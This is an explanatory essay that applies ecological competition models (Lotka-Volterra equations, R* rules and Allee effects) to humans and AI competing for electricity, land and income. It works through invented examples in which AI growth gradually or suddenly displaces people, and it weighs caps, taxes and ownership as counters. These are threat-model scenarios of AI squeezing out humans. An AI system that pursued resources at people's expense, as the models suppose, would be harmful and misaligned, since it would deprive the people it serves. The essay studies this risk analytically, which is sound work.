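# Bifurcations and tipping points in models of humans and AI competing for resources

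## Treating humans and AI as two competing populations

Population models are equations that describe how the size of a population changes over time. Biologists built them for animals, microbes and diseases, and economists later borrowed them for firms and technologies. More recently, some researchers and essayists have applied these models, or the same reasoning without equations, to humans and artificial intelligence, treating them as two populations that compete for energy, land, materials or income. In some of these models both populations last indefinitely, while in others, or in the same models with slightly different numbers, the human population or its share of resources shrinks to nothing. Mathematicians call the border between two such outcomes a bifurcation, and popular writers often call it a tipping point.

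### The vocabulary of a growth model

A population here is any stock of things that come into being and wear out, such as the cars registered in a city or the people who drive them. Its growth rate is the increase per existing member, like the interest rate on a savings account. A constant growth rate produces compound growth, which no real population sustains for long because room or food runs short. The level at which growth stops is the carrying capacity, which for a car park with 200 spaces is 200 cars.

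The Soviet biologist Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), measured both quantities for a single-celled animal, *Paramecium caudatum*. He put five of them into half a cubic centimetre of nutrient medium and counted them daily for six days. From the averages he worked out that each animal could add 2.309 new ones a day in an empty tube, and that the tube held 375 at most. He joined the two numbers by thinking of "vacant places". With about 20 animals in the tube, roughly 95 per cent of the places were vacant and the population grew by 44.5 a day, close to its full potential of 47. At 137 animals it grew by 200 a day. At 369 it grew by fewer than 14, since hardly any places remained. In symbols, with N for the population, r for the growth rate in an empty tube and K for the carrying capacity:

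dN/dt = r N (1 − N/K)

The left side is the change in N per unit of time, and the bracket is the share of places still vacant.

A tube with 375 animals is at an equilibrium, a state that does not change by itself. A bath with the tap running and the plug out also reaches an equilibrium, at the depth where water leaves as fast as it arrives. An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if a small disturbance sends the system away for good. The empty tube is an unstable equilibrium, because adding a single animal is enough to start the population growing.

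The numbers r and K are parameters, which stay fixed while the population changes. A small change in a parameter usually shifts the equilibria only slightly. A bifurcation occurs when a small change alters how many equilibria there are or which of them are stable. For example, a plastic ruler pressed at both ends stays straight under light pressure, but past a certain force the straight position becomes unstable and the ruler bows to one side.

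One of the oldest biological examples is Ronald Ross's model of malaria, which he wrote down in 1908 and 1911. Gause considered it the first attempt to describe the struggle for existence mathematically. In a district with fewer than about 40 mosquitoes per person, the disease dies out. Above that threshold, it settles at a fixed share of the people, however many cases there were at the start. The threshold is a bifurcation because the long-run outcome changes in kind as the parameter, the number of mosquitoes per person, crosses it.

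### From fish markets to technologies

Pierre-François Verhulst derived the older, single-population equation in 1838 to describe human numbers, and Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered it in 1920. The two-population equations came partly from the study of fish catches. Umberto D'Ancona had collected catch records from Trieste, Venice and Fiume, and his future father-in-law, the mathematician Vito Volterra, set out to explain them. *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction* describes how Volterra reasoned by analogy with the physics of gases, treating big fish as "colliding" with small fish and, with some probability, eating them. Unknown to Volterra, Alfred Lotka had already reached the same equations through work on chemical reactions. Gause found D'Ancona's data unconvincing but the mathematics valuable.

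Those were equations for predators and prey. In 1926 Volterra also treated species that do not eat each other and merely want the same food, Lotka carried that analysis further in 1932, and Gause tested it on cultures of yeast and protozoa. Gause's version of the equations needs one new idea, that a rival can occupy your vacant places too. With H for the human population and A for the AI population, it reads:

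dH/dt = r_H H (1 − (H + aA)/K_H)

dA/dt = r_A A (1 − (A + bH)/K_A)

K_H is the level at which humans would settle without AI, and K_A is the level at which AI would settle without humans. The competition coefficient a converts units of AI into the number of human places they take, and b does the reverse. LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation* explains that with a coefficient of 2, one rival hinders a population as much as two of its own members do, while with a coefficient of ½, it takes two rivals to do the harm of one member. For Gause, the coefficient was zero when two species live off different things, close to one when they use the same things in much the same way, and large when the rival uses the environment wastefully. If A is measured in megawatts of computing instead of individuals, a is the number of human places taken per megawatt, and a value of 2 or ½ can't be interpreted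 without knowing the unit.

Mustafin and Kantarbayeva (2021), in *Resource competition and technological diversity*, point out that these equations postulate only that each population holds the other back, and leave open what they compete for and how. This vagueness is a weakness, since the values of a and b have to come from somewhere else, but it also made the equations easy to apply in other fields. Mustafin and Kantarbayeva credit the economist Batten with first applying them to technologies that replace one another. About a decade later, in the 1990s, others applied them to firms. *A New Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition With Strategic Aggression* (2020) suggests reading the two populations as the capital of two computer companies. Machinery and money have therefore been treated as populations before, and the AI case is new because the other population is people.

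This does not make the equations reliable. Gause wrote in his preface that even in the laboratory, competition often did not go as the simple theory predicted.

### What an AI population could be

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) defines the AI population as the set of AI systems in use at a given time, including all copies and variants. Counting systems is awkward because the same model can run as one copy or as a million. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) avoids this problem by counting fixed units of compute. The installed electrical power of data centres would also work, and the economist Anton Korinek has modelled machines as agents in an economy. The human population, H, can likewise be the number of people or the resources they command. "Displacement" means something very different in each case, since an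 economy could push the human share of income close to zero without at first causing any deaths.

Humans and AI need only some of the same resources. Both use electricity, land, minerals and whatever money buys them. *The Limits to AIs*, a blog essay that Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, describes competition for land, which AI needs for solar panels and people need for fields. The same hectare cannot easily serve both. Bardi then argues that the overlap is limited, because panels do best in deserts, where few people live. He estimates, without giving a source, that 30 to 40 per cent of the ice-free land is poor for solar power and decent for humans. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion piece, makes a similar point about oxygen and organic food, which humans need and machines do not. In the equations, less overlap means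 smaller values of a and b.

The idea that machines and people might depend on each other, or compete, is much older than these models. Samuel Butler supposed in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us for their existence, a guess that Lo and Zhao take as their starting point. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew the opposite conclusion, in a passage that became widely known when Joy (2000) quoted it in the Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us*. Moravec noted that South America's marsupials died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. He expected superior robots to have the same effect on humans in a completely free market. Even without attacking anyone, robotic industries would bid against each other for matter, energy and space, raising the price beyond what humans could pay.

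The price mechanism does not depend on the marsupial analogy, and even some optimists concede it. According to Mohseni, the economics writer Noah Smith expects well-paid work for most people even if AI does every task better, because the total amount of AI is limited. Smith makes an exception if energy converts readily into computing, since it could then be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

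*Serious Games* (2025) proposes modeling this contest as a war of attrition, a game in which two rivals hold out for a prize, losing more the longer they wait, until one gives up. The game doesn't use growth equations, so it has no carrying capacities.

### The objection that people own the machines

One objection to treating AI as a competing species is that AI is capital, which people own and allocate. Paramecia reproduce on their own, whereas a data centre exists because a company decided to build it, a lender agreed to finance it and an authority agreed to zone the land. On this view, AI's "growth rate" is the sum of such decisions, and calling AI a species wrongly presents them as a natural process.

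I think the equations for competing populations require only a stock that grows in proportion to its own size and slows as places fill up. The stock doesn't have to be a species, have heredity or want to survive. Whether AI fits that description depends on how its growth is funded. It fits in Lo and Zhao's model because each unit of compute earns revenue and attention that lead to more units. If most of the money came instead from investors or a government with its own reasons for spending, growth would not be proportional to the existing stock and the equation would have the wrong form.

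The remaining objection is that humans decide what the machines do. Moravec responded to an early version of it. In a scenario that Elon University recounts, robot factories in the asteroid belt build copies of themselves, but parent companies control the factories and people control the companies. Moravec asked what happens when such a company goes bankrupt and leaves its machines there. A less exotic reply is that owners also compete with each other, and competition may leave them without a real choice.

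Scientific American illustrates this with two future states run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to the comfort of its humans, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology, grows stronger, and may in time absorb the first. As an invented numerical example, suppose two owners start with equal stocks of machines, and one expands its stock by 20 per cent a year and the other by 30. After thirty years the faster owner has about eleven times as much as the slower one, and the growth rate of their combined stock has risen from 25 per cent to more than 29. The combined rate rises even though neither owner changes its own rate, because the faster owner holds a growing share of the machines.

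Farm horses are a useful precedent because every horse had an owner. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. Each farmer was free to keep his team, but the price and capabilities of tractors still determined how many animals remained overall.

The reply assumes that spending on people slows growth. While people are the customers and the workers, a firm that serves them badly tends to shrink, and the Scientific American story works only because it removes that condition at the outset. Lo and Zhao's model shows a similar dependence. AI lineages that spend part of their resources on helping humans can outgrow purely selfish ones, provided that people restore the helpful systems first after a widespread failure and that the lineages cannot restore themselves. The advantage disappears if either condition is weakened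 enough. The reply also assumes that the owners cannot agree on limits and that no one imposes any. Moravec recognised this gap, writing that governments tax and that taxes on robot labour could support humans in style, "perhaps for a long while". The objection therefore succeeds to the extent that people can act together, which depends on politics and cannot be derived from a growth equation.

Even if the objection holds entirely and AI remains a tool, the models still have two uses. One is to describe a contest between people. If AI has no goals of its own, then in Mohseni's account the second party is whoever controls it, and what matters is how much those people care about everyone else. His model describes bargaining rather than growth, but the population models can be reinterpreted in the same way, with A as the owners' machines and H as the resources left to people who own none.

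The other use is to show which decisions would make a difference, which matters to anyone who insists that the growth of AI is a human decision. In Mustafin and Kantarbayeva's equations, the equilibrium at which both populations persist depends on the carrying capacities and the competition coefficients, but not on the growth rates. With invented numbers again, if both capacities are 100 and both coefficients are ½, humans and AI each settle at about 67. If AI's growth rate is halved, they still settle at 67, only later. If AI's carrying capacity is raised to 150 instead, humans settle at 33. In these equations, slowing AI's growth only delays the equilibrium, whereas a permanent limit on how much power or land AI may use changes it.

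Such models raise three questions that are easily confused. The first is whether a threshold exists or the human share changes gradually as a parameter changes, which depends on the form of the equations. The second is where the threshold lies. That depends on the parameter values, so two people who agree on the equations can disagree about it completely. The third is whether anyone could tell that the threshold was near. Ross's malaria equations had a threshold, which he put at about 40 mosquitoes per person, and a health officer could in principle count the mosquitoes. For humans and AI, someone would first have to establish which quantity corresponds to the number of mosquitoes.

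## The transcritical bifurcation: how a stronger competitor displaces a weaker one

In the competition equations for humans and AI, the quantity that corresponds to Ross's mosquitoes is AI's carrying capacity, set against the human one and weighted by how much AI crowds people. With H' and A' as shorthand for dH/dt and dA/dt, those equations are:

H' = r_H H (1 − (H + aA)/K_H)

A' = r_A A (1 − (A + bH)/K_A)

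Suppose utilities keep building power stations for data centres, so that K_A rises while every other parameter stays fixed. The effect on people depends on the product of the two competition coefficients, ab.

### Four equilibria and a threshold

At an equilibrium H' and A' are both zero. Each equation is a product, so it gives zero either when the population is zero or when the large bracket is. Two possibilities for each population make four equilibria:

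- nobody: H = 0 and A = 0
- humans alone: H = K_H and A = 0
- AI alone: H = 0 and A = K_A
- both: H = (K_H − aK_A)/(1 − ab) and A = (K_A − bK_H)/(1 − ab)

The formulas for "both" come from setting the two brackets to zero, which gives H + aA = K_H and A + bH = K_A. Replacing A in the first equation with K_A − bH and solving for H gives the number of humans.

The empty state is always unstable, since either population grows if someone introduces it. To test the AI-alone state, put a handful of people into a world where AI has settled at K_A. Human numbers are so small that H hardly counts inside the bracket, and the growth rate of the handful is

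r_H (1 − aK_A/K_H)

This is the human invasion growth rate. A small number of humans will multiply if it is positive, which makes the AI-alone state unstable, and die out if it is negative. The sign changes at K_A = K_H/a, where AI at its carrying capacity takes up all K_H human places. When humans are at their carrying capacity, a small AI population grows at the rate r_A (1 − bK_H/K_A), which is positive once K_A exceeds bK_H.

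*Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) defines a newcomer's fitness as this initial growth rate and relates coexistence to it. A more formal analysis gives the same answer. Near the AI-alone equilibrium, small disturbances grow or shrink at two characteristic rates, called eigenvalues. One is −r_A, which is always negative, and the other is the human invasion growth rate, so the equilibrium's stability depends only on the second.

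K_A therefore has two critical values. AI can enter a human world when K_A is above bK_H, and humans can enter an AI world when K_A is below K_H/a. If ab is less than 1, bK_H is the smaller value, and between the two each population can grow when rare, so they coexist. If ab is greater than 1, K_H/a is the smaller value, and between the two neither population can grow when rare, so the outcome depends on the starting point, which is called bistability. *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion* (2019) sorts the outcomes by the competition coefficients alone, with coexistence when both are below 1 and bistability when both are above 1. That works when the carrying capacities are equal or the coefficients already include their ratio. Otherwise, the comparison has to include K_H and K_A.

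### Weak competition and the long decline

Suppose K_H is 10 and a and b are both 0.5. AI can enter once K_A passes 5, and humans disappear when K_A reaches 20. Between those values, the human population is (10 − 0.5K_A)/0.75.

With equal capacities, at K_A = 10, the human population is 6.67 units. It falls to 1.33 at K_A = 18 and to zero at 20 and above. Each extra unit of K_A removes two thirds of a unit of humans, whether it is the sixth or the nineteenth. Because the decline is this steady, anyone waiting for a sudden drop will miss it, and by K_A = 18 humans have already lost 87 per cent of their original number.

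Below K_A = 20, the coexistence equilibrium is stable and the AI-alone equilibrium is unstable. The two move closer together as K_A rises, and they meet at 20. Above 20, the AI-alone equilibrium is stable, and the coexistence formula gives a negative number of people (−1.33 at K_A = 22), which is impossible. This exchange of stability is called a transcritical bifurcation. *Stable coexistence in indefinitely large systems of competing species* (2024) describes the same gradual loss in larger communities and contrasts it with a pitchfork bifurcation, in which an equilibrium loses its stability abruptly.

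The point where H reaches zero, K_A = 20, may also be the wrong threshold to worry about. If H stands for the resources that people command, and people cannot live on fewer than 2 units, displacement comes at K_A = 17. At that point H falls below a minimum that someone has to specify, and it does so smoothly, without a bifurcation.

Mustafin and Kantarbayeva say that the species with the higher carrying capacity always wins, but their stability conditions contradict this. At K_A = 18, AI's carrying capacity is almost twice that of humans, yet the two populations coexist.

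### Strong competition and the sudden exit

Now let a and b both be 1.5. AI can enter a human world only when K_A exceeds 15, and humans can return to an AI world only when K_A is below 6.67.

Suppose the model starts with 10 humans and no AI, and K_A rises slowly. Below 15, any small AI population dies out and the human population returns to 10. Above 15, a small AI population grows until no humans are left. Lowering K_A to 14 again does not restore the human population. A small human population can grow only once K_A falls below 6.67. This lag is called hysteresis, and fold bifurcations produce it too.

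| K_A | Humans, weak competition | Humans, strong competition, starting almost without AI | Humans, strong competition, starting almost without humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 10 | 0 |
| 14 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The break at K_A = 15 is also a transcritical bifurcation. Between 6.67 and 15 there is an equilibrium with both populations present, but it is a saddle, which means that the system approaches it from some directions and moves away from it in others. The saddle lies at 4 humans and 4 AI when K_A = 10, and at 8.8 humans and 0.8 AI when K_A = 14. At 15 it reaches 10 humans and no AI, where it meets the humans-alone equilibrium and the two exchange stability. Under weak competition, the equilibrium that loses its stability at 20 has a stable one close by, so the long-run outcome barely changes as K_A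 passes 20. Under strong competition, the saddle has a negative amount of AI once K_A passes 15, so the nearest stable equilibrium without negative populations is the one with no people.

So transcritical bifurcations are gradual, as commonly described, in systems that start in stable coexistence. *Multistability and regime shifts in microbial communities* reports the same pattern in a model of microbes that compete for nutrients. One state changes smoothly into another if the ranges of nutrient supply that support them only touch, but if the ranges overlap, species abundances jump, and they jump back at a different supply. In the table, the ranges for coexistence and AI alone touch at 20 under weak competition, while the ranges for humans alone and AI alone overlap from 6.67 to 15 under strong competition.

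Inside the overlap, the starting populations determine which competitor wins. *Critical Slowing Down along the Separatrix of Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition* (Chatterjee and Acharyya, 2022) simulates an example with rabbits and sheep. Rabbits alone settle at 3, sheep alone settle at 2, and there is a saddle with one unit of each. A curve through the saddle, called the separatrix, divides the starting points that lead to a win for the rabbits from those that lead to a win for the sheep. When the simulation started close to this curve, both populations drifted towards the saddle and stayed near it for a while before one of them died out. For starting points above the saddle, the delay grew logarithmically as the distance to the curve shrank, so each halving of the distance added about the same amount of time. Two populations can therefore appear balanced for a long time even though no stable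 balance exists.

"Abrupt" describes how the outcome depends on K_A rather than how fast events happen. When K_A is just above 15, the first AI multiplies slowly because its invasion growth rate is barely positive.

### What the growth rates do

The two critical values of K_A, like the equilibria, do not depend on the growth rates. Each growth rate multiplies a whole bracket, so it affects how fast a population changes but not whether it grows or shrinks. The growth rates affect the outcome only in the overlap under strong competition, where they help determine which side of the dividing curve the populations start on. For example, if both capacities are 10 and both populations start at 1, the population with the higher growth rate wins.

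This has puzzled biologists for decades, because rapid reproduction looks like an obvious advantage. James Mallet (2012), in an article that shares its title, *The struggle for existence*, with Gause's book, describes facing the problem with two butterfly species in Ecuador. They eat the same plants and meet in a strip about five kilometres wide between dry and wet forest. He had supposed that each species kept the other out of its own kind of forest by growing faster there, but in the equations such a difference in growth rates could not produce a border.

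Mallet blames the notation. Verhulst's original equation had no carrying capacity in it, only a growth rate and a crowding term that he subtracted from it. Pearl popularised the version with K, partly because it suited his method of fitting curves, and Gause took it over. (Pearl also used it to predict that the population of the United States would level off at 197 million.) For two populations, Verhulst's form is:

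H' = H (r_H − c_HH H − c_HA A)

A' = A (r_A − c_AA A − c_AH H)

Here c_HA is the amount by which one unit of AI lowers the human growth rate, and the other coefficients are defined similarly. For any fixed set of parameter values, both versions produce identical curves, but they differ in what stays constant when a growth rate changes. In Verhulst's form, the human carrying capacity is r_H/c_HH, so it rises and falls with r_H.

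The threshold then depends on the growth rates. *Sharp approximation and hitting times for stochastic invasion processes* (2022) gives the condition for a newcomer to invade in terms of births, deaths and crowding. For people entering a world occupied by AI, the condition is r_H > r_A c_HA/c_AA.

In the weak case with K_A = 10, if humans grow at 2 per cent a year and AI at 30 per cent when uncrowded, the crowding coefficients are 0.002 for humans on humans, 0.001 for AI on humans, 0.03 for AI on AI and 0.015 for humans on AI. If AI's growth rate doubles to 60 per cent and the crowding coefficients stay the same, AI's carrying capacity doubles to 20 and humans disappear. Humans also disappear if their own growth rate halves to 1 per cent instead. In the version with fixed carrying capacities, the human population would stay at 6.67 after either change.

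The earlier conclusion that slowing AI only delays the outcome assumes that the slowdown halves both the speed at which AI expands and the speed at which it shrinks when overcrowded. A slowdown that adds to AI's losses, such as removing machines, can change the outcome even if K_A is a fixed parameter. Mallet discusses a puzzle that the ecologist Ginzburg raised in 1992, in which culling a constant fraction μ of a population each year lowers its equilibrium from K to K(r − μ)/r. Suppose K_A is 20, AI grows at 30 per cent, and a rule forces owners to scrap an extra 10 per cent of their machines every year. AI's effective carrying capacity falls to 13.3, and under weak competition humans settle at 4.44 instead of zero.

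The evidence from living things favours a link between growth and carrying capacity. Mallet cites a combined analysis of 128 studies in which toxins slowed the growth of aquatic species. The species' equilibrium numbers fell almost in proportion, with a slope of 0.94, although this relation explained only about half the variation.

Either form could describe data centres. If firms keep building until the return on another machine no longer covers its wear, anything that raises the return or reduces the wear also raises the equilibrium, as in Verhulst's form. If the grid operator refuses connections above a certain total, a fixed K_A is the better description. Even a fixed number of sites need not fill up. Mallet works out a case in which birds disperse at random among nest boxes and die if they land on an occupied one. If each bird produces 0.5 young a year and 20 per cent of the adults die,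 only 60 per cent of the boxes are full at equilibrium. Companies that can look up which sites are vacant would fill a larger share.

The growth-rate form is common in applied work, such as *Modeling species co‐occurrence effects to inform invasive barred owl management*, which deals with owls that crowd out a rarer species. It also allows thresholds with causes unrelated to food or space. In *The effect of "fear" on two species competition* (2022), one competitor's fear of the other lowers its growth rate. Past a critical level of fear, a transcritical bifurcation ends coexistence and the frightened species dies out. Falling human birth rates would have the same effect in these equations, whatever their cause.

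### One resource and one survivor

A more explicit model adds a variable for the contested resource, which the competition equations leave out. Let R be the amount of that resource, say electricity, that is currently unused. Both populations grow faster when R is high, and both reduce R as they grow.

According to *Ecology theory disentangles microbial dichotomies* (2023), a single population grows and draws R down to the level, called R*, where its gains just cover its losses. If two populations live on the same resource, the one with the lower R* keeps growing at levels where the other is already shrinking, and it eventually holds R too low for the other to survive. *A graphical theory of competition on spatial resource gradients* (2011) traces this R* rule to work by MacArthur, by León and Tumpson, and by David Tilman between 1972 and 1982, though the rule is usually associated with Tilman.

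As an invented example, suppose that humans lose 2 per cent of their number a year and gain 0.01R, while AI loses 30 per cent to wear and gains eR, where e stands for how efficiently AI turns the resource into more AI:

H'/H = 0.01R − 0.02

A'/A = eR − 0.3

Humans break even at R = 2 and AI at R = 0.3/e. The two levels are equal at e = 0.15. Humans exclude AI when e is lower than this, and AI excludes humans when e is higher.

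A short calculation, which Volterra used for his own equations, proves this. Dividing the first line by 0.01 and the second by e, then subtracting the second from the first, cancels R and leaves 0.3/e − 2. The quantity (ln H)/0.01 − (ln A)/e therefore changes at that constant rate, however the resource supply fluctuates. If e is above 0.15, the rate is negative and the quantity falls without bound. AI cannot grow without bound on a limited resource, so H must go to zero.

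The crossing may be very hard to notice, because change is slow when the parameters are only just past the threshold. At e = 0.151 AI already displaces humans eventually, but while humans hold R at 2, a small AI population gains 30.2 per cent a year and loses 30 per cent, so it needs about 350 years to double. At e = 0.16 it needs 35 years, and at e = 0.2 it needs 7. Once AI is dominant, the few remaining humans would take more than 5,000 years to halve at e = 0.151, and about 140 years at e = 0.2. In this example the human population can never halve in less than about 35 years, because it cannot shrink faster than its losses of 2 per cent a year.

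Fast early growth doesn't show which competitor will win either. Suppose that e is 0.14, so that humans eventually win, and that R begins at 10 because nobody has used the resource much. AI then grows by 110 per cent a year and humans by 8. AI keeps growing until R falls below 2.14, then shrinks and eventually disappears. Rapaport and Veruete (2017), in *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat*, note that a species can dominate for a while without being the final winner. They prove the exclusion result for the chemostat, a culture vessel with a constant inflow of nutrients and outflow of everything. Their proof allows growth curves of any shape, as long as more food always means faster growth, but it requires every species to wash out at the same rate. They describe the problem as still open for such general growth curves when loss rates are unequal. The invented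 example has unequal loss rates but straight-line growth curves, so the short calculation covers it.

AI can also cross the threshold without becoming more efficient, if its hardware lasts longer. At e = 0.1 its break-even level is 3. Raising e to 0.15 lowers that level to 2, and so does reducing hardware losses from 30 to 20 per cent a year. More electricity doesn't change who wins. If supply doubles, the winner becomes more numerous and draws R down to the same level as before. In the weak case, by contrast, a larger K_A itself pushed people out.

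With a single resource, human numbers stay at their full level up to e = 0.15 and are zero above it, with no gradual decline. There is also none of the overlap that makes strong competition hard to reverse. At exactly 0.15, any mixture of humans and AI can persist. *Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models* (2022) calls the corresponding case fine-tuned. Mustafin and Kantarbayeva explain the sharp switch by showing that two populations with a single common food correspond to competition equations in which a equals 1/b, so ab is exactly 1. The two critical values of K_A then coincide, leaving no range between them for coexistence. A small extra term in the equations can undo this exact balance.

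The R* rule also assumes constant conditions and equal access. *Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models* finds that regular environmental variation can let two species share one resource. In the invented example, a varying supply alone would not allow coexistence, because R cancels. The growth or loss rates would have to vary too, or growth would have to level off when the resource is plentiful.

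Unequal access can change the result more drastically. In *Coexistence under hierarchical resource exploitation* (2019), one species takes what it needs first and the other lives on the remainder. Both survive if the second species has the lower R*, and the second does not reduce the first. If the law gave people first claim on electricity, they would keep their full numbers, and an AI population with a lower R* would live on what they left. If AI had both first claim and the lower R*, humans would disappear. A market gives first claim to the highest bidder, which is why Moravec expected robotic industries to price people out.

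### A resource that only humans use

People could also avoid displacement by having a resource of their own to live on. Mustafin and Kantarbayeva find that the number of technologies coexisting in a steady state cannot exceed the number of resources that limit them. A second resource makes coexistence possible but does not guarantee it.

When e = 0.2, AI holds R at 1.5. Humans gain 1.5 per cent a year from the shared resource and lose 2 per cent, so their population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year. Suppose they also have a resource that AI can't use, which adds 0.01(1 − H/10) to their annual growth rate. This is up to 1 percentage point when the population is small, and less as it grows. A small human population now grows by 0.5 per cent a year and settles at H = 5, where the extra resource exactly offsets the 0.5 per cent decline. AI also persists as long as the supply of R exceeds what those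 people use.

With the extra resource, the human population again declines gradually as e rises, settling at 2 when e = 0.25 and reaching zero at e = 0.3. Without it, the population collapsed suddenly at e = 0.15. To protect people against AI of any efficiency, the extra resource would have to cover their entire 2 per cent losses by itself, at least while they are few.

This protection lowers the value of a in the competition equations. Mustafin and Kantarbayeva reproduce MacArthur's derivation of the crowding coefficients, which adds up, resource by resource, how much the two populations take and assumes that resources adjust much faster than populations. A resource that only humans use increases how much humans crowd each other but not how much AI crowds humans.

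All of this treats the two resources as substitutes, so that more of one makes up for less of the other, but many resources are not substitutes. Mustafin and Kantarbayeva instead use a rule under which growth depends only on the scarcest essential input, as when a crop without enough water gains nothing from more fertiliser. If people need both food and R, then once AI pushes R below 2 they decline however much food there is. A food limit can still produce coexistence under this rule, but by protecting AI. At e = 0.14, humans with unlimited food would draw R down to 2, which is too low to sustain AI. If limited food keeps human numbers low, R can stay at 2.14 and both populations survive.

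Scientific American's two examples, oxygen and organic food, are essential inputs of this kind. Extra oxygen can't make up for having no land. Food is a separate human resource only to the extent that AI can't take the land and energy needed to grow it.

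## The saddle-node bifurcation: how coexistence can vanish without a gradual decline

In the competition equations, AI takes less from people as people have less. Suppose competition is weak, both carrying capacities are 10, and the resources that people command, H, grow at up to 2 per cent a year. An AI population of 10 then takes 1 per cent of H a year, whether H is 10 or 0.1. Because the loss stays proportional to H, the human equilibrium can fall gradually to zero.

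Now suppose AI takes a fixed 0.04 units a year, however much people have left. That is 0.4 per cent of 10 units but 4 per cent of 1 unit, which is more than people can regrow. Each loss makes the next one harder to replace. This kind of feedback can produce a saddle-node bifurcation, or fold, in which a stable equilibrium and an unstable one meet and vanish.

The competition equations cannot produce a fold on their own. A fold occurs when two coexistence equilibria meet, but these equations have at most one, because setting each of their brackets to zero gives a straight line and two different straight lines cross at most once. Producing a fold requires changing the model so that at least one of the lines curves.

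### Where the feedback could come from

Three mechanisms could do this, and all three are assumptions about how humans and AI would interact.

Human institutions may need a minimum scale. A power grid or a hospital system needs enough users and taxpayers to cover its fixed costs, and below that number it may fail outright instead of shrinking in proportion. Biologists know the corresponding pattern as an Allee effect, after the ecologist who found in 1931 that animals can do worse when there are few of them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Lotka-Volterra Competition Model*, write it for a single population as:

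H' = rH(1 − H/K)(H − m)

If m lies between 0 and K, the Allee effect is strong, and a population below m dies out. If m is zero or slightly negative, the effect is weak, and growth slows at low numbers without reversing. With K = 10 and m = 2, a population of 3 recovers to 10 and a population of 1 disappears, even without a competitor. The threshold m is probably tiny for bare human survival, since people lived in small bands for most of their history. It could be much larger for an economy that can build power stations and make medicines.

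AI might also take a fixed amount of the resource before people get any. This assumes that contracts, laws or force keep its use constant even when people run short. In an ordinary market, a shortage would raise prices and some AI operators would cut back, so anyone making this assumption needs to explain why they would not.

The remaining mechanism is political. If influence follows income, people who lose income also lose the power to tax AI or limit its resource use, so AI uses more as they become poorer. The feedback could instead stabilise coexistence, because each person has one vote regardless of income and hardship can lead more people to vote.

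Feedbacks of this general type appear in a published model of humans and AI, though not one about resources. *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition* (2022) uses the Ising model from the physics of magnets. Every human and every AI unit is in one of two states and influences the others, and the overall state can change abruptly as the AI share of the population varies. In *Dynamics of feedback Ising model*, Ma, Sudakow and colleagues (2025) study a related model in which the overall state also alters how strongly the units influence each other, and find parameter ranges with two stable states.

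### The simplest fold

The fixed draw gives the shortest calculation. Suppose AI has reached its own cap and takes a constant flow h from people:

H' = rH(1 − H/K) − h

With r = 0.02 a year and K = 10, the first term is what people regrow each year. It is zero when they hold nothing, rises to a peak of rK/4 = 0.05 when they hold 5 units, and falls back to zero at 10. On a graph it is a hump, and AI's draw is a horizontal line. If the line lies below the top of the hump, it crosses twice, at

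H = (K/2)(1 ± √(1 − 4h/(rK)))

Between the two crossings, people regrow more than AI takes, so H rises. Outside them, H falls. The upper crossing is therefore a stable equilibrium and the lower one is unstable. As h rises, the two crossings approach each other, and at h = 0.05 they meet at the top of the hump. Above 0.05, the line lies entirely above the hump, so H falls whatever its level.

| AI's draw h | Stable equilibrium | Unstable equilibrium | Largest sudden loss people can recover from |
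|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.032 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.042 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.048 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.049 | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.051 | none | none | – |

Before the threshold, people's equilibrium holding falls from 10 units to 5, and it falls faster towards the end. They lose about half a unit over the first 0.01 of draw and 0.7 over the last 0.001. But they never settle at 4 units or 2, which could have served as a later warning. At h = 0.049 people still hold 5.71 units indefinitely, and at h = 0.051 they eventually hold nothing.

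The political mechanism lowers the threshold. Suppose AI takes a base amount each year when people hold all 10 units, plus 0.004 a year for every unit they have lost. The equilibria then meet when the base amount is 0.032, with people at 6 units. Without the political feedback, a draw of 0.032 would have left people safely at 8 units.

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, report Thompson and Sieber's distinction between safe and dangerous bifurcations. After a safe bifurcation the system settles in a new state near the old one, while after a dangerous one it moves to an unrelated state. A fold is dangerous in this sense and the gradual transcritical bifurcation is safe, even though the human population ends at zero in both cases.

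### The delay after the threshold

Crossing the fold doesn't cause an immediate collapse. Let x = H − 5 be the distance from the top of the hump, and let δ = h − 0.05 be the amount by which AI's draw exceeds the threshold. The equation becomes

x' = −(0.002x² + δ)

Near x = 0 the speed is only δ, so a small excess makes for a very slow passage. The time needed to cross a short stretch is its length divided by the speed. Adding up these times from H = 10 to H = 0 gives

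T = (2/√(0.002δ)) · arctan(5√(0.002/δ))

This comes to about 510 years for h = 0.06, 2,020 years for h = 0.051, and 6,800 years for h = 0.0501. Near the threshold, cutting the excess of h over it to a quarter roughly doubles the delay.

At h = 0.051, people spend about 1,350 of the 2,020 years falling from 6 units to 4, and at the slowest point they lose 0.02 per cent of what they hold in a year. They lose the last two units in about 64 years. These times depend on the growth rate. If r were 20 per cent a year and AI's draw were ten times as large, the whole decline would be ten times as fast, taking about 200 years.

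The delay makes a crossing hard to notice. Suppose people have settled at 6.22 units under a draw of 0.047, and AI raises its draw to 0.049. They lose 0.16 units in the first century and eventually settle at 5.71. If AI then raises its draw to 0.051, they lose 0.18 units in the first century after that increase and eventually decline to zero. Someone watching H alone would have to distinguish a loss of 2.6 per cent in a century from one of 3.1 per cent, and ordinary good and bad years would easily hide the difference.

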